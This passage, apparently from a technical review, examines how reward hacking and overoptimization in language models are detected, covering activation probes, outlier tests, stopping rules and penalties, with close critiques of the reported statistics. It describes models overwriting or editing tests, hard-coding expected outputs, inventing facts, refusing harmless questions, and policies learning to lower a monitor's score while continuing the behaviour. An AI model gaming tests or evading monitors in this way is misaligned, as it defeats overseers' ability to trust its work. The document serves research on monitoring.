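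To check the monitor's decisions, GPT-4o read each prompt and answer and judged whether the answer exploited the evaluation described in the prompt. The table gives the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for direct answers without written reasoning:

| Share of hacking data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
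| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (hack) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These high F1 scores are hard to interpret because F1 depends heavily on the share of responses that are hacks, which the paper doesn't report. If a share $q$ of an adapter's responses are hacks, a monitor that flags every response has a precision of $q$, a recall of 1 and an F1 of $2q/(1+q)$. Such a monitor would match the 0.784 for Qwen's hack adapter if GPT-4o judged 64% of the responses to be hacks, and the 0.961 for Llama's if the share was 92%.

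Another problem is that recall in the top row is undefined if the control adapter never hacked, because there were no hacks to find. Perhaps the researchers counted this case as 1, or averaged the F1 scores for hacks and honest answers, weighted by their numbers. With the weighted average, a monitor that flags nothing would score 0.93 if 5% of responses were hacks. The paper doesn't report an AUROC, false positive rate, or separate figures for precision and recall that would show how to interpret the score.

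### What the labels record

The classifiers' training labels record which adapter wrote a response, not whether the response is a hack. If the hack adapter answers 30 of 100 prompts honestly, the tokens of those 30 answers are still labeled as hacking. A classifier that identifies the adapter perfectly would match every label, but it would wrongly flag the 30 honest answers.

The two adapters were also trained on data from different sources, so their responses probably differ in subject, length and tone as well as honesty, and any of these differences could help a classifier separate them. The appendix reports the classifiers' accuracy at each layer, but this too measures how well they tell the two adapters apart.

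In the paper's evaluation, both adapters answered the same prompts, so the monitor could not succeed by detecting differences between prompts. The mixed adapters show that it does not depend on one exact set of weights. But their data came from the same two datasets, so a monitor that detected traces of School of Reward Hacks would also give scores that rise with that dataset's share of the mixture. GPT-4o's labels are the only check on individual responses, and the missing figures limit what can be concluded from them. A third adapter, trained on honest answers to the School of Reward Hacks prompts, would help test whether the monitor is detecting the dataset. If the monitor scored this adapter's responses as high as the hack adapter's, it would be.

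### The same monitor in new tasks

In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) applied the monitor to tasks it had not seen. The main task is a modified version of ALFWorld, a text-based household game in which the model reasons and then chooses an action at each step. They added actions that raise the reward without completing the task, such as choosing an easy grader. The game records these exploits, so no judge has to interpret them.

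| Model | Adapter | Average monitor score | Reported exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Control | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| Qwen | 10% hacking data | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| Qwen | 50% hacking data | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| Qwen | Hack | 0.966 | 1.9% |
| Llama | Control | 0.005 | 0% |
| Llama | Hack | 0.751 | 0% |
| Falcon | Control | 0.075 | 4.3% |
| Falcon | Hack | 0.999 | 0% |

Qwen's exploit rates appear to count each exploit twice. Each rate is roughly the sum of two other columns that are always equal, and halving the rates gives the total of 184 exploits that the paper reports elsewhere. Halving them doesn't change the comparison between adapters.

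The monitor still separates each model's control adapter from its hack adapter, but its score predicts exploits poorly. Qwen's control adapter has an average score almost exactly at the first paper's 0.5 threshold, although it hardly ever cheats. The adapter with 10% hacking data scores lower than the control but cheats about 16 times as often. Of Falcon's two adapters, only the control adapter cheats at all.

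Wilhelm and Kao conclude that a high score identifies a latent state that leads to an exploit only in some contexts. But a monitor that detects the adapter would produce the same pattern. All the adapters played the same modified game, so a simple lack of opportunity does not explain why Qwen's hack adapter cheats so rarely.

They also trained a new predictor on summaries of the score to estimate whether Qwen's next action would be an exploit. Its AUROC was 0.769, and flagging the riskiest 20% of steps caught 68% of exploits. Since exploits made up only 2.5% of steps, about one flag in twelve was correct. The predictor may have done well partly by identifying the adapter with 50% hacking data, since that adapter accounted for most of the exploits.

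In another test, the researchers subtracted a "reward-hack direction" from the activations while the model was running. This reduced cheating by some of the mixed adapters, so the direction affects behaviour. But they computed the direction by contrasting benign and hacking activations, so subtracting it could partly undo the fine-tuning without targeting reward hacking specifically.

### Labels for each response

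*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided adapter labels by having one model, Qwen3-8B, produce both the honest and the dishonest examples. The model had up to three turns to solve each programming problem, and in one version of the task it could edit the tests as well as its solution. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the 173,561 attempts based on the final files, and a simple rule labelled the rest. In a blind check of 305 attempts, a human annotator agreed with 97% of the labels.

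The main activation-only monitor in this paper uses activations from two layers to score every token of the final turn, then averages the eight highest scores. In the 300-token example, this method would give 0.95 instead of 0.185. The researchers compared honest and dishonest attempts at the same problem so that a monitor could not do better by learning which problems tend to lead to cheating. The average AUROC was 0.987 on 239 problems not used in training. At a false positive rate of 1%, recall was 92% overall but only 71% where the model could edit the tests.

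A classifier that used 22 simple features of the final code and tests reached 0.985. These features include which test cases the model removed and whether the expected outputs appear in its code. They worked better than activations when the model edited the tests, but worse when the tests were read-only and the model hard-coded answers. A monitor that combined both reached 0.997, with 99% recall at the same false positive rate.

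The definition of a hack used in the training labels greatly affected the monitor's accuracy. If the labels count only successful exploits, an attempt where the model deletes a failing test but another test still fails becomes a negative example. In the task with editable tests, a linear activation monitor trained on such labels had an AUROC of only 0.30 for detecting attempts to cheat by any method, so it usually ranked them below honest work. The same type of monitor reached 0.96 when the labels counted all attempts as hacks.

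This is much better evidence of output-level detection than Wilhelm and colleagues' F1 scores, but the system prompt encouraged cheating. It told the model to make the tests pass by any means necessary and, when the tests were read-only, said hard-coding the expected outputs was acceptable. When Jiang and colleagues removed this encouragement, the model still cheated in 19.5% of attempts with editable tests. The monitor caught 82% of these, but it also flagged 3% of honest attempts at a threshold meant to flag 1%. With read-only tests, removing the encouragement reduced cheating from 22% to 0.9% of attempts, and the monitor caught 73% of the remaining 37 cases.

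### How early the signal appears

An early signal would let a developer stop a response before it does harm. Wilhelm and colleagues measured the token scores while the models reasoned for about 64 to 512 tokens before answering. Llama's scores were high at first and then declined, whereas Qwen's rose towards the end. Falcon's scores rose late with little hacking data and were more even with more of it.

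These curves show average scores, not how accurate an early decision would be. The monitor's published rule averages scores over the whole reasoning section, so it can flag a response before the final answer but not halfway through the reasoning. For a direct answer, it needs the complete text. Asking for reasoning also raised the scores of Llama and Falcon adapters trained on data containing 5% or 10% hacking examples, while the control adapters' scores stayed low.

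Jiang and colleagues measured their activation-only monitor's accuracy partway through the final turn. Its AUROC was 0.83 after a quarter of the turn, 0.92 after half and 0.98 after 90%. The monitor could also use information from earlier turns, and the first quarter of the final turn ended, on average, 60% of the way through the whole attempt. The researchers did not mark where the cheating began in each response, so they can't tell whether the monitor detected it before it started.

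### Hacking that arises in reinforcement learning

A model fine-tuned on examples of hacking learns to imitate them. Under reinforcement learning, the policy has to find an exploit itself, and the reward then makes that exploit more common. The exploits and the activations behind them could differ between the two methods. Wilhelm and colleagues describe fine-tuning on examples in their main text, but write in an appendix that they trained the adapters with GRPO, without giving a reward function there. Their study is therefore not clear evidence about hacks that a policy discovers.

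*From Rebound to Remedy* studied such hacks in Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. Both policies learned to overwrite the function that tested their code, replacing the tests with print statements, although no prompt suggested it. To build a detector without training on these hacks, the researchers wrote 80 pairs of sentences about other subjects. Each pair contrasted a shortcut, such as closing support tickets without fixing the problem to improve a metric, with the honest alternative. They subtracted the average activation of the honest sentences in 60 pairs from that of the shortcut sentences to get a "shortcut" direction $d$, and kept the other 20 pairs to check it. They scored each response by the dot product $h\cdot d$.

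This score separated hacks from other responses with an AUROC of 0.970. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.57, so style did not explain the result. The average shortcut score stayed stable in training runs where the policy could not edit the tests.

The method still uses examples of reward hacking, but these are sentences that describe it. They transferred well from other subjects to code. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering a model with directions taken from coding tasks also reduced reward hacking in other domains.

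A probe can have a high AUROC and still add nothing to a simple check of the text. The blog post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small experiment in which a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to copy a wrong number from the prompt because a faulty grader accepted it. A probe detected this with an AUROC of 0.998, against 0.54 for a control trained on shuffled labels, but checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt detected it perfectly. Just before the model began to answer, the probe's AUROC was 0.565, close to chance. When the grader also required written steps, the model learned to solve the problems honestly, so the probe was never tested on a disguised hack. This was a single run on a toy task, but a program can also find rewritten tests in the text, so the same objection applies to probes that detect them.

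Transfer was worse for a hack that is harder to check. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) rewarded Qwen3-4B for biographies that were detailed, accurate and well written. The policy learned to add many facts, including false ones. Their probe, trained on other datasets, detected 68% of the positive examples in its training data but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during reinforcement learning. Poor transfer may not explain the whole drop, because recall on training data tends to overstate performance and the policy was being trained against the probe.

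Jiang and colleagues had a more encouraging result with a policy trained against a different detector, which read only text. The activation monitor, which was not used in that training run, flagged 96% of the policy's shortcuts. However, these shortcuts came from the same kind of coding task as the monitor's training examples.

### Known hacks and new ones

When the examples are good, a supervised monitor can be more sensitive than an outlier test, because the examples show which direction to check. With 128 latent entries and a 1% false positive rate, the Mahalanobis test needs a shift of about 6.4 standard deviations to flag a response half the time. A probe that measures movement along the right direction needs a shift of only 2.3.

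A probe trained on known hacks can miss exploits that lie in other directions. Suppose the activations of SFT responses are centred on (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each entry, and all known hacks lie near (6, 0). The probe might flag any response whose first entry is above 3. It would then miss a new exploit at (0, 6), but an outlier test would flag it because its squared Mahalanobis distance is 36. The outlier test would also flag a harmless change of style at (0, 6), which the probe would ignore.

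A developer could use both, but the supervised monitor requires examples of the relevant kind of hacking. None of the monitors above learned from responses that exploit a reward model trained on human preferences, so their results may not carry over to the refusals and padding that InfoRM detects. The GPT-4-labelled responses from the InfoRM and energy-loss experiments would be a good training set for a probe. The acceptable and overoptimized examples could come from the same policy, which would remove the adapter problem. Testing the probe on a symptom left out of training, such as repetition, would show whether it can recognise a new kind of overoptimized output.

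## Using a detector's signal to change training

A developer can act on a detector's signal in four ways: stop the run, choose settings for the next run, penalise outputs through the reward, or ask people to label more comparisons of the kind that the detector flags. Stopping and choosing settings need only a run-level signal, while penalties and labelling usually need a score for each response. The methods covered so far use their signals as follows:

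| Signal | Stop the run | Choose settings | Penalise outputs | Choose what to label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | – | – | UWO | No better than random in a 2022 test |
| Last-layer uncertainty | Helps pick AdvPO's final checkpoint | – | AdvPO | Some Bayesian versions |
| CSI | A proposed rule | Bottleneck size and $\beta$ | – | – |
| Mahalanobis distance | MOP | $\beta$ and IBL's strength | IBL | – |
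| Energy loss | – | – | EPPO | – |
| Trained probes | – | – | Wong and colleagues' biography experiment | – |

### A stopping rule for the CSI

Because the CSI has no natural threshold, Miao and colleagues compare each change in it with the changes before it. Let $C_t$ be the CSI at measurement $t$ and $\Delta_t = |C_t - C_{t-1}|$ the size of the latest change. The run stops as soon as

$$\frac{\Delta_t}{\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\Delta_i} > 10$$

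The run stops when the latest change is more than ten times the average of all earlier changes. If that average is 2, a change of 25 stops the run (a ratio of 12.5), but a change of 15 does not (a ratio of 7.5). The researchers chose the limit of 10 empirically and call it relatively large. Because the rule uses a ratio, rescaling the latent space doesn't affect it.

The rule suits the sudden jump in the CSI observed with an ordinary reward model, but it never responds to a steady drift. If the CSI rises by 5 at every measurement, the ratio is always 1, even after the CSI has gone from 50 to 550. The rule can also be slow to respond to accelerating growth. If each change is twice as large as the one before, the rule stops the run only at the eleventh measurement, when the change is 1,024 times the first.

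A moderate jump also makes the next one harder to detect, because it raises the average. Suppose ten changes average 2 and the next is 15, which doesn't stop the run. The average rises to 3.2, so a change of 25 doesn't stop the run either, although it would have without the earlier jump. The CSI has then risen by 40 in two measurements without triggering the rule.

For the same reason, measuring more often can make the rule less sensitive. Suppose random variation between test responses produces an average change of 2, and overoptimization then raises the CSI by 100 over 100 training steps. Measuring every 100 steps gives a ratio of about 50. Measuring every 10 steps gives ten changes of about 10 each. The first of these has a ratio of about 5 and the later ones have lower ratios, so the run continues.

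Very small early changes cause the opposite error. If the policy hardly moves at first and the CSI changes by 0.1 twice, a change of 1.5 gives a ratio of 15 and stops the run, even if changes of that size would be routine later. The ratio is especially unreliable at the second measurement, because the "average" is then a single earlier change. At the first measurement there are no earlier changes, so the formula divides by zero. The published pseudocode starts its loop there, so anyone implementing it has to add a special case.

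The rule uses the absolute change in the CSI, so a sharp fall also stops the run, even though a fall usually means that the policy has moved back towards the SFT model. The pseudocode measures the CSI after updating the policy, so when the rule triggers, the policy in memory is the one that produced the jump. A developer would want to return to the previous checkpoint.

The appendix that describes the rule reports no run that used it. Most of these problems have simple fixes, such as skipping the first few measurements, counting only increases, and limiting the total rise. A limit of three times the starting value would end the run with the steady drift from 50 after 20 measurements.

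### Stopping on MOP

MOP is easier to turn into a stopping rule because it has an expected starting value. With 500 test responses and a p-value threshold of 0.01, a policy whose responses still resemble the SFT model's should produce about 5 flags, give or take 2. Fifteen flags would be hard to explain by chance. A fixed limit on MOP would also eventually detect a slow drift. The filtering of SFT responses described earlier raises the baseline somewhat.

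In their October 2025 paper, Miao and colleagues tested early stopping with MOP on Llama2-7B. They trained the policy against an ordinary reward model and used InfoRM only for monitoring. GPT-4 compared the policy's responses with the SFT model's on AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful prompts. The policy stopped early did substantially better than the one trained for the full run with the same reward model, and also better than the one trained with a KL penalty. The appendix doesn't specify what value or change in MOP ended the run.

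MOP's improvement over the full run is encouraging, but the full run is an easy baseline to beat. The ordinary policy's win rate fell markedly late in training, so stopping at many earlier points would have helped. Stopping at a fixed step or a fixed KL divergence would be a useful control. Training an InfoRM model just for monitoring is justified only if MOP chooses a better stopping point than these simpler rules.

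The advantage over the KL penalty is more surprising, because in the simulations by Gao and colleagues the penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. One possible explanation is that the KL penalty was a weak competitor on these prompts. The same paper compares policies trained against InfoRM with policies trained against the ordinary reward model, with and without the penalty. For Llama2-7B, the percentages of comparisons that the InfoRM policy won and lost were:

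| Opponent | Anthropic-Helpful | AlpacaFarm | Anthropic-Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 58.5 – 13.9 | 55.1 – 15.6 | 63.6 – 7.6 |
| Ordinary, with KL penalty | 64.4 – 9.9 | 45.2 – 19.9 | 34.9 – 28.4 |

On Anthropic-Helpful, the InfoRM policy beat the policy trained with a KL penalty by more than it beat the one trained without it, so the penalty seems to have hurt performance there. The penalty helped somewhat on AlpacaFarm and a great deal on Anthropic-Harmless. The early-stopping results leave out harmlessness prompts, where overoptimization was worst and the KL penalty helped most.

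Early stopping ends training on every kind of prompt at once, and harmlessness prompts would also test this basic limitation. A policy may begin to refuse innocent questions while its other answers are still improving. The developer then has to give up the later improvements or accept the refusals.

### Choosing the bottleneck's size and strength

A detector can also help a developer choose between complete training runs when there is no gold reward. When Miao and colleagues compared versions of InfoRM, the version with 128 latent entries and $\beta = 0.1$ did best on both the CSI and win rates judged by GPT-4. The policy trained with this version also produced the responses closest to the SFT model's in the latent-space plots.

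The comparison between latent sizes is not quite fair, though, because each CSI presumably comes from the latent space of that policy's own reward model. If every entry varies equally, distances, and therefore the CSI, would be about 41% larger with 256 entries than with 128 even if the policies behaved identically. Changing $\beta$ can alter the scale too, because stronger compression pulls the latent vectors towards the origin. Dividing each CSI by the typical distance between SFT responses in the same space would make the comparison fairer.

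MOP avoids the problem of scale. In 2025, Miao and colleagues used it to choose $\beta$ for Llama2-7B on Anthropic-Helpful prompts. MOP rose sharply late in training when $\beta$ was below 0.1. It stayed low when $\beta$ was 0.1 or higher, and the researchers conclude that reward hacking was completely mitigated at those values. The threshold was also 0.1 for $\gamma$, the strength of the IBL penalty.

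These results rule out weak settings but don't identify the best one, since MOP stays low for every value from 0.1 upwards. The researchers chose 0.1 because a stronger bottleneck might discard information that people care about, and a stronger IBL penalty would leave the policy less freedom. In practice, they use the weakest setting that keeps MOP low. Win rates judged by GPT-4 support this choice, because they also peaked at 0.1 for both parameters.

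The win rates are especially important for choosing $\gamma$, because a stronger IBL penalty should lower MOP whether or not the responses improve. The choice of $\beta$ is less circular, but $\beta$ changes the reward model and, if the researchers used the same encoder for both, also the monitor. Measuring all the policies with one fixed InfoRM model would separate $\beta$'s effect on the policies from its effect on the monitor.

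### What a penalty does to the evidence

Using a detector to stop a run or choose its settings selects only weakly for low detector scores, because the developer makes a single choice among a few policies, such as 20 checkpoints or five runs. A penalty based on the detector's score affects the reward of every response the policy writes during training, and each update makes responses with a low penalty more likely. Training therefore selects for a policy with a low detector score, so a low score is no longer independent evidence that overoptimization is absent.

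For example, suppose that half of 1,000 responses are overoptimized. Before the penalty, the detector flags 80% of the overoptimized responses and 5% of the acceptable ones, for a total of 425 flags. Only 17% of the unflagged responses are overoptimized. Now suppose that after training with the penalty, half of the responses are still overoptimized, but the detector flags only 5% of either kind. Half of the unflagged responses are then overoptimized, the same share as among all responses, so the absence of a flag provides no information. The number of flags has still dropped to 50, which could be mistaken for success.

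This is an extreme case, but in experiments with other monitors, policies have learned to lower the monitor's score while continuing the behaviour it is meant to detect.

A penalty based on a detector's score can lower that score whether or not it prevents overoptimization. To tell whether the penalty worked, the developer needs a measurement that the training did not optimize.

The problem is weaker but still present when the same InfoRM encoder produces both the reward and the monitoring signal. MOP was much closer to an independent measurement in the early-stopping test, where the policy trained against an ordinary reward model.

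### Which results for IBL and EPPO are independent?

The papers on IBL and EPPO both report the quantity they penalise, but both also use other evidence:

| Evidence | Policies trained with IBL | Policies trained with EPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers in InfoRM's latent space | Penalised quantity | Separate |
| Final-layer energy loss | Not reported | Penalised quantity |
| GPT-4's labels of overoptimized responses | Separate | Separate |
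| GPT-4's win rates | Separate | Separate |
| Claude and human judges | Not reported | Separate |

The consistently low MOP under IBL is mainly evidence that the policy responded to the penalty, as are the latent-space plots in which IBL policies stay close to the SFT responses. Miao and colleagues instead describe the low MOP as further confirmation that the method mitigates reward hacking.

Using the same signal for training and evaluation matters most in the comparison with other reward models. In a test with Llama2-7B and AlpacaFarm prompts, the researchers compared how well IBL, ensembles and WARM prevented overoptimization. Citing budget constraints, they measured this only by outliers in InfoRM's latent space. IBL penalises a policy for moving away from the SFT responses in that space, and training against an ensemble does not. IBL would therefore probably produce fewer outliers even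 if the methods prevented overoptimization equally well.

GPT-4's win rates give a fairer comparison, with the same model and prompts. The IBL policy beat the policy trained on an ensemble's mean by 43.8 to 18.4, the worst-case version by 38.1 to 21.8, and WARM by 49.4 to 13.8. These win rates don't show that less overoptimization was the reason GPT-4 preferred its responses, because a policy can also win by giving more useful answers to ordinary questions.

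GPT-4's labels are a more direct measure of overoptimization, and GPT-4 labeled a smaller share of responses as overoptimized with IBL. IBL policies also wrote shorter responses than policies trained with InfoRM alone, without losing to them in win rates. Neither the reward nor the penalty explicitly depends on word count, so the shorter responses are reasonable evidence of less padding.

However, the same version of GPT-4, GPT-4-1106-preview, both compared responses on AlpacaFarm and labelled overoptimized ones, so the two kinds of judgment are not independent. If it overlooks confident false claims, for example, both results will be too favourable. Its labels also influenced the detector's design, since the researchers preferred Mahalanobis distance partly because it separated the labelled responses. Human judges would help, especially if they looked for problems outside GPT-4's list of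 symptoms.

The independent evidence for EPPO is better. In Miao and colleagues' histograms, responses labelled as overoptimized disappeared with EPPO. They also show that the remaining responses had a low energy loss and that energy loss grew much less than with ordinary PPO, but these results are less useful because EPPO directly penalizes growth in energy loss.

The drop in outliers in InfoRM's latent space is also independent evidence. InfoRM is a separate network that encodes the finished text, so the policy could lower its energy loss without moving its responses closer to the SFT responses in that space. Measuring energy loss in policies trained with IBL would provide a similar independent check on IBL.

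A developer can penalise one detector's score and keep a second detector out of training. This worked well for Jiang and colleagues, who penalised a text-based detector's score and kept their activation monitor out of the run. But the second detector gradually loses its independence if the developer keeps changing training settings until it stops flagging outputs. The developer therefore also needs a test that plays no part in these decisions, such as a final round of human judgments.

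### Collecting labels where the detector fires

Stopping, tuning and penalising all leave the reward model's errors in place, but new preference labels can correct them. A developer could collect these labels through iterated RLHF, using the detector to choose which responses people compare and pairing each flagged response with another response to the same prompt.

The two-dimensional example from the section on last-layer uncertainty shows why this could be efficient. With a matrix built from differences between embeddings, the response at (1, 3) had an uncertainty of 3.00 after 50 comparisons, and another comparison of the same kind would not change that. One comparison between (1, 3) and (1, 0) would reduce the uncertainty to 0.95, and ten such comparisons would reduce it to 0.32.

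Labeling flagged responses also handles false alarms better than penalizing them. If a flagged response is good, a penalty still pushes the policy away from it, but a person who prefers it to a worse response gives the reward model evidence that unusual responses can be good. The developer also needs to update an outlier detector after retraining InfoRM, because retraining changes the latent space and the old mean and covariance no longer apply. Even with a new mean and covariance, the detector would keep flagging good responses of this kind unless the developer added some of them to the reference distribution.

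Collecting human labels only for responses the detector flags has two limits. First, if every member of an ensemble makes the same error, the members won't disagree and the response won't get a new label. Labeling some randomly chosen responses as well would help. Second, if raters prefer padded answers, having them label more padded answers will strengthen the reward model's preference for padding.

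Direct evidence from language models is not very encouraging so far, since Gleave and Irving got a negative result with ensemble disagreement. But that result may not apply to a policy late in training, whose outputs can be much further from the preference data. The papers on CSI, MOP and energy loss use their signals for stopping, tuning or penalties instead.

Some related methods change preference labels without asking people. Miao and colleagues cite work by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao from 2024 and by Rashidinejad and Tian from 2025 that repeatedly moves the labels towards what the reward model has learned. For instance, if the label gives a probability of 1 that response A is better and the reward model gives 0.6, moving the label halfway changes it to 0.8. This can reduce the influence of a mistaken label, but it doesn't add the policy's new outputs to the dataset. If the reward model is confidently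 wrong, moving labels towards its predictions also makes the error harder to correct.

A good test of relabelling would give two groups of raters the same number of comparisons, with one set chosen by the detector and the other chosen at random from the policy's outputs. Researchers could then retrain a reward model on each set, continue both runs, and have human judges compare the resulting policies. Fewer flags from the original detector wouldn't be enough to show which policy is better, since the detector-chosen comparisons are meant to change the responses it flags.

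## False positives, missed cases and the quality of the labels

False alarms do little harm if people check the flagged responses, but automatically discarding or penalising them requires low error rates. Most of these detectors have no published error rates.

### Measured error rates

The table shows the most direct evidence on how well each signal detects overoptimization:

| Signal | Compared with | Result |
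|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | The reward model's actual error | Weak relation in a 2022 test |
| Last-layer uncertainty | Gap between proxy and gold reward during a run | Correlations of 0.984 and 0.994 |
| CSI | Outliers in plots, with GPT-4's labels | No error rate |
| Mahalanobis distance and MOP | GPT-4's labels | Histograms, no error rate |
| Energy loss | GPT-4's labels | Histograms |
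| Jiang and colleagues' activation monitor | Labelled attempts to cheat on code tests | AUROC 0.987, with 92% recall at a 1% false positive rate |
| "Shortcut" direction | Rewritten test functions | AUROC 0.970 |
| Wong and colleagues' probe | False facts in biographies | Recall of about 30% |

Only the last three rows give error rates for single outputs, and none of them covers the refusals and padding that policies learn from a reward model trained on human preferences. Miao and colleagues report no AUROC, precision, recall or false positive rate for MOP, and reported none for the CSI in 2024. They could calculate all four for the Mahalanobis distance from their existing data, because every policy response in their histograms has both a distance and a label.

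Knowing only how many responses the test flags and how many GPT-4 labels as overoptimized would put an upper limit on the test's precision. Suppose the test flags 40% of a policy's responses at some checkpoint, and GPT-4 labels 30% of the same responses as overoptimized. Even if the test flags every response in that 30%, a quarter of its flags are wrong. Its precision is therefore at most 75%, and lower if it misses any of the overoptimized responses.

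Measuring a low false positive rate requires many acceptable responses. If a detector flags 10 of 1,000 acceptable responses, its true false positive rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 1.8%. With 100 acceptable responses, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would raise no false alarms in more than a third of such tests.

There is less evidence about whole runs than the number of datasets suggests. MOP rose when the researchers trained each of four models against an ordinary reward model, but the fifteen datasets mostly add measurements of those same runs. A detector that misses half of all bad runs would still catch all four about 6% of the time. Estimating MOP's false-alarm rate would also require healthy control runs.

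### Outliers in an ordinary reward model

The most direct evidence of false positives comes from reward models without a bottleneck. In 2024, Miao and colleagues plotted the same kinds of responses in the latent spaces of InfoRM and an ordinary reward model, and marked the responses that GPT-4 had labelled as overoptimized. The outliers consistently matched the labels in InfoRM's latent space, but some outliers in the ordinary model's space were responses that GPT-4 had not labelled as overoptimized. The 2025 paper makes a similar comparison and reaches the same conclusion.

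The researchers explain that an ordinary embedding retains information unrelated to human preferences, so a response can have an unusual topic or format and still be good.

This is a reason to be cautious about last-layer uncertainty, which Zhang and colleagues compute from an ordinary embedding. They compare outputs with the preference data instead of the SFT responses, so the result doesn't transfer directly. But an unusual topic could raise their score in the same way, and a high correlation over a training run would not reveal this.

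However, these plots don't show how often outliers in an ordinary embedding are false positives, because the researchers circled the problem regions but didn't count the responses in them. In InfoRM's latent space, a response's distance from the SFT mean separated the labelled responses only when the researchers scaled it by the covariance. They show only the plots for the ordinary embedding, so the scaled distance might work better there than the plots suggest.

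Testing the method would require a lot of data. If a developer estimates the covariance matrix of a 4,096-entry embedding from 4,096 or fewer SFT responses, the matrix can't be inverted, and the estimate remains noisy even with several times as many responses. Standard corrections for noisy covariance matrices exist, so the method may still work.

### How good are GPT-4's labels?

Any error rate from these experiments would be only as reliable as GPT-4's labels. Miao and colleagues checked the labels in the energy-loss experiments, where two experts agreed with GPT-4 on 195 of 200 dialogue responses (97.5%). Sampling error alone makes any agreement rate from about 94% to 99% plausible.

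GPT-4's 97.5% agreement with the experts could hide many missed cases if few of the 200 responses were overoptimized. If only 10 were, a judge that always answered "No" would agree with the experts 95% of the time, and GPT-4 could have missed 5 of the 10 and still reached 97.5%. If 100 were, five disagreements would be a small error however they were distributed. Separate agreement rates for the responses the experts accepted and rejected would resolve this.

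Even a small number of wrong labels can distort a detector's measured accuracy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are overoptimized, and GPT-4 misses 10 of them and wrongly labels 15 acceptable responses "Yes". Its labels are 97.5% correct. A perfect detector would flag all 50 overoptimized responses and no others, but only 40 of them would be labeled "Yes", out of 55 "Yes" labels in total. Its measured precision would be 80% and its recall 73%.

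Labeling errors can also make a detector look better than it is. If GPT-4 tends to mislabel long answers as repetitive, and long answers tend to have a large Mahalanobis distance, the detector's flags will match GPT-4's labels on responses that are merely long.

Agreement with experts shows that GPT-4 applies its criteria much as people do, but not that the criteria capture overoptimization. Their wording excludes milder cases, since a response counts as repetitive only if it "severely" repeats similar sentences, and as irrelevant only if it "extensively" departs from the question. Mild padding therefore falls in the histograms' normal group, although it is probably one of the first signs of overoptimization.

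The criterion for excessive caution applies to refusals of general questions that don't directly concern security. This sensibly exempts refusals of dangerous requests, but it leaves unclear how GPT-4 should judge the refusal of a harmless question about a dangerous subject, such as why serial killers evaded the police. Such questions are presumably most common among the harmlessness prompts, where overoptimization was worst.

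The criteria don't cover false claims. One sample answer in the 2024 paper, from a model that the researchers compared with InfoRM's policy, explains how people discovered that the Earth is round. It claims that Aristotle believed the Earth was a flat disk, but he argued that it was a sphere. The answer is fluent, relevant and not especially repetitive, so GPT-4 should label it "No". The mistake may be an ordinary factual error, but an answer from a policy that had learned to invent convincing details for reward would get the same label.

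The habits that Eisenstein and colleagues observed would mostly pass too. A policy that answers everything in lists, or avoids errors by leaving numbers out of its summaries, doesn't refuse, repeat itself or change the subject.

A label closer to the definition of overoptimization would use the reward as well as the text. For example, a response could count as overoptimized if the proxy reward model scores it above the SFT model's answer to the same prompt but people prefer the SFT model's answer. This label would include a false claim that earned a high reward and exclude a bad answer that the reward model scored low. It would still include some ordinary reward errors that the policy did not exploit. In a simulation, the gold reward model could replace people in the comparison, which would make it practical to label thousands of responses.

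It is also unclear how much the internal signals add, because GPT-4 finds all three symptoms on its list by reading the text. A simple program could count repeated phrases and search for typical refusals, and a small text classifier could check whether the answer is about the question. None of the papers on CSI or MOP compares its detector with such a baseline. Calculating a Mahalanobis distance should take less compute than asking GPT-4 about every response, but it may not take less than counting repeated phrases.

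### Improvement or exploitation?

The basic objection to outlier detectors is that distance from the SFT responses can't by itself separate improvement from exploitation.

Miao and colleagues found that the policy's normal responses stayed close to the SFT responses in InfoRM's latent space. If improvement produced outliers, some of these normal responses should have moved away from the SFT responses.

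In the 2024 evaluation, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained against InfoRM to the SFT model by 57.0% to 16.0% on helpfulness prompts and by 57.1% to 16.6% on harmlessness prompts, while the CSI stayed low. A policy can therefore improve a lot without producing many outliers.

A policy can improve without the test flagging many more of its responses. InfoRM computes the reward from the latent vector, so the vector has to change for the reward to rise. But the SFT model's own responses vary in quality, and the policy can improve by consistently writing like the SFT model at its best. Suppose the latent vector has 128 independent Gaussian entries, reward rises along one direction, and the policy's responses match the best of 16 SFT responses to each prompt. Their average then moves about 1.8 standard deviations in that direction. The test would flag about 1.4% of them, only slightly more than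 the 1% it flags among SFT responses.

The reply is weaker for improvements that go beyond anything the SFT model writes. A policy might learn to ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, or to check its own calculations. If the SFT model never did either, such responses could be outliers because they are better. The published experiments may contain few such responses, since they used brief PPO training on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

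An easy test would be to run InfoRM on excellent answers from human experts or from a much stronger language model. If the detector flagged 30% of them, a large distance would not be enough to show exploitation. If it flagged about 1%, the researchers' reply would be much more convincing.

Researchers could also ask people to compare each of the policy's responses with the SFT model's answer to the same prompt, then report the share of clearly better responses that the detector flags. A low share would answer the objection directly. The histograms don't show this share because their normal group includes every response without one of GPT-4's symptoms, whether it is much better than the SFT model's answer or almost identical to it.

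### Small harmless changes in 128 dimensions

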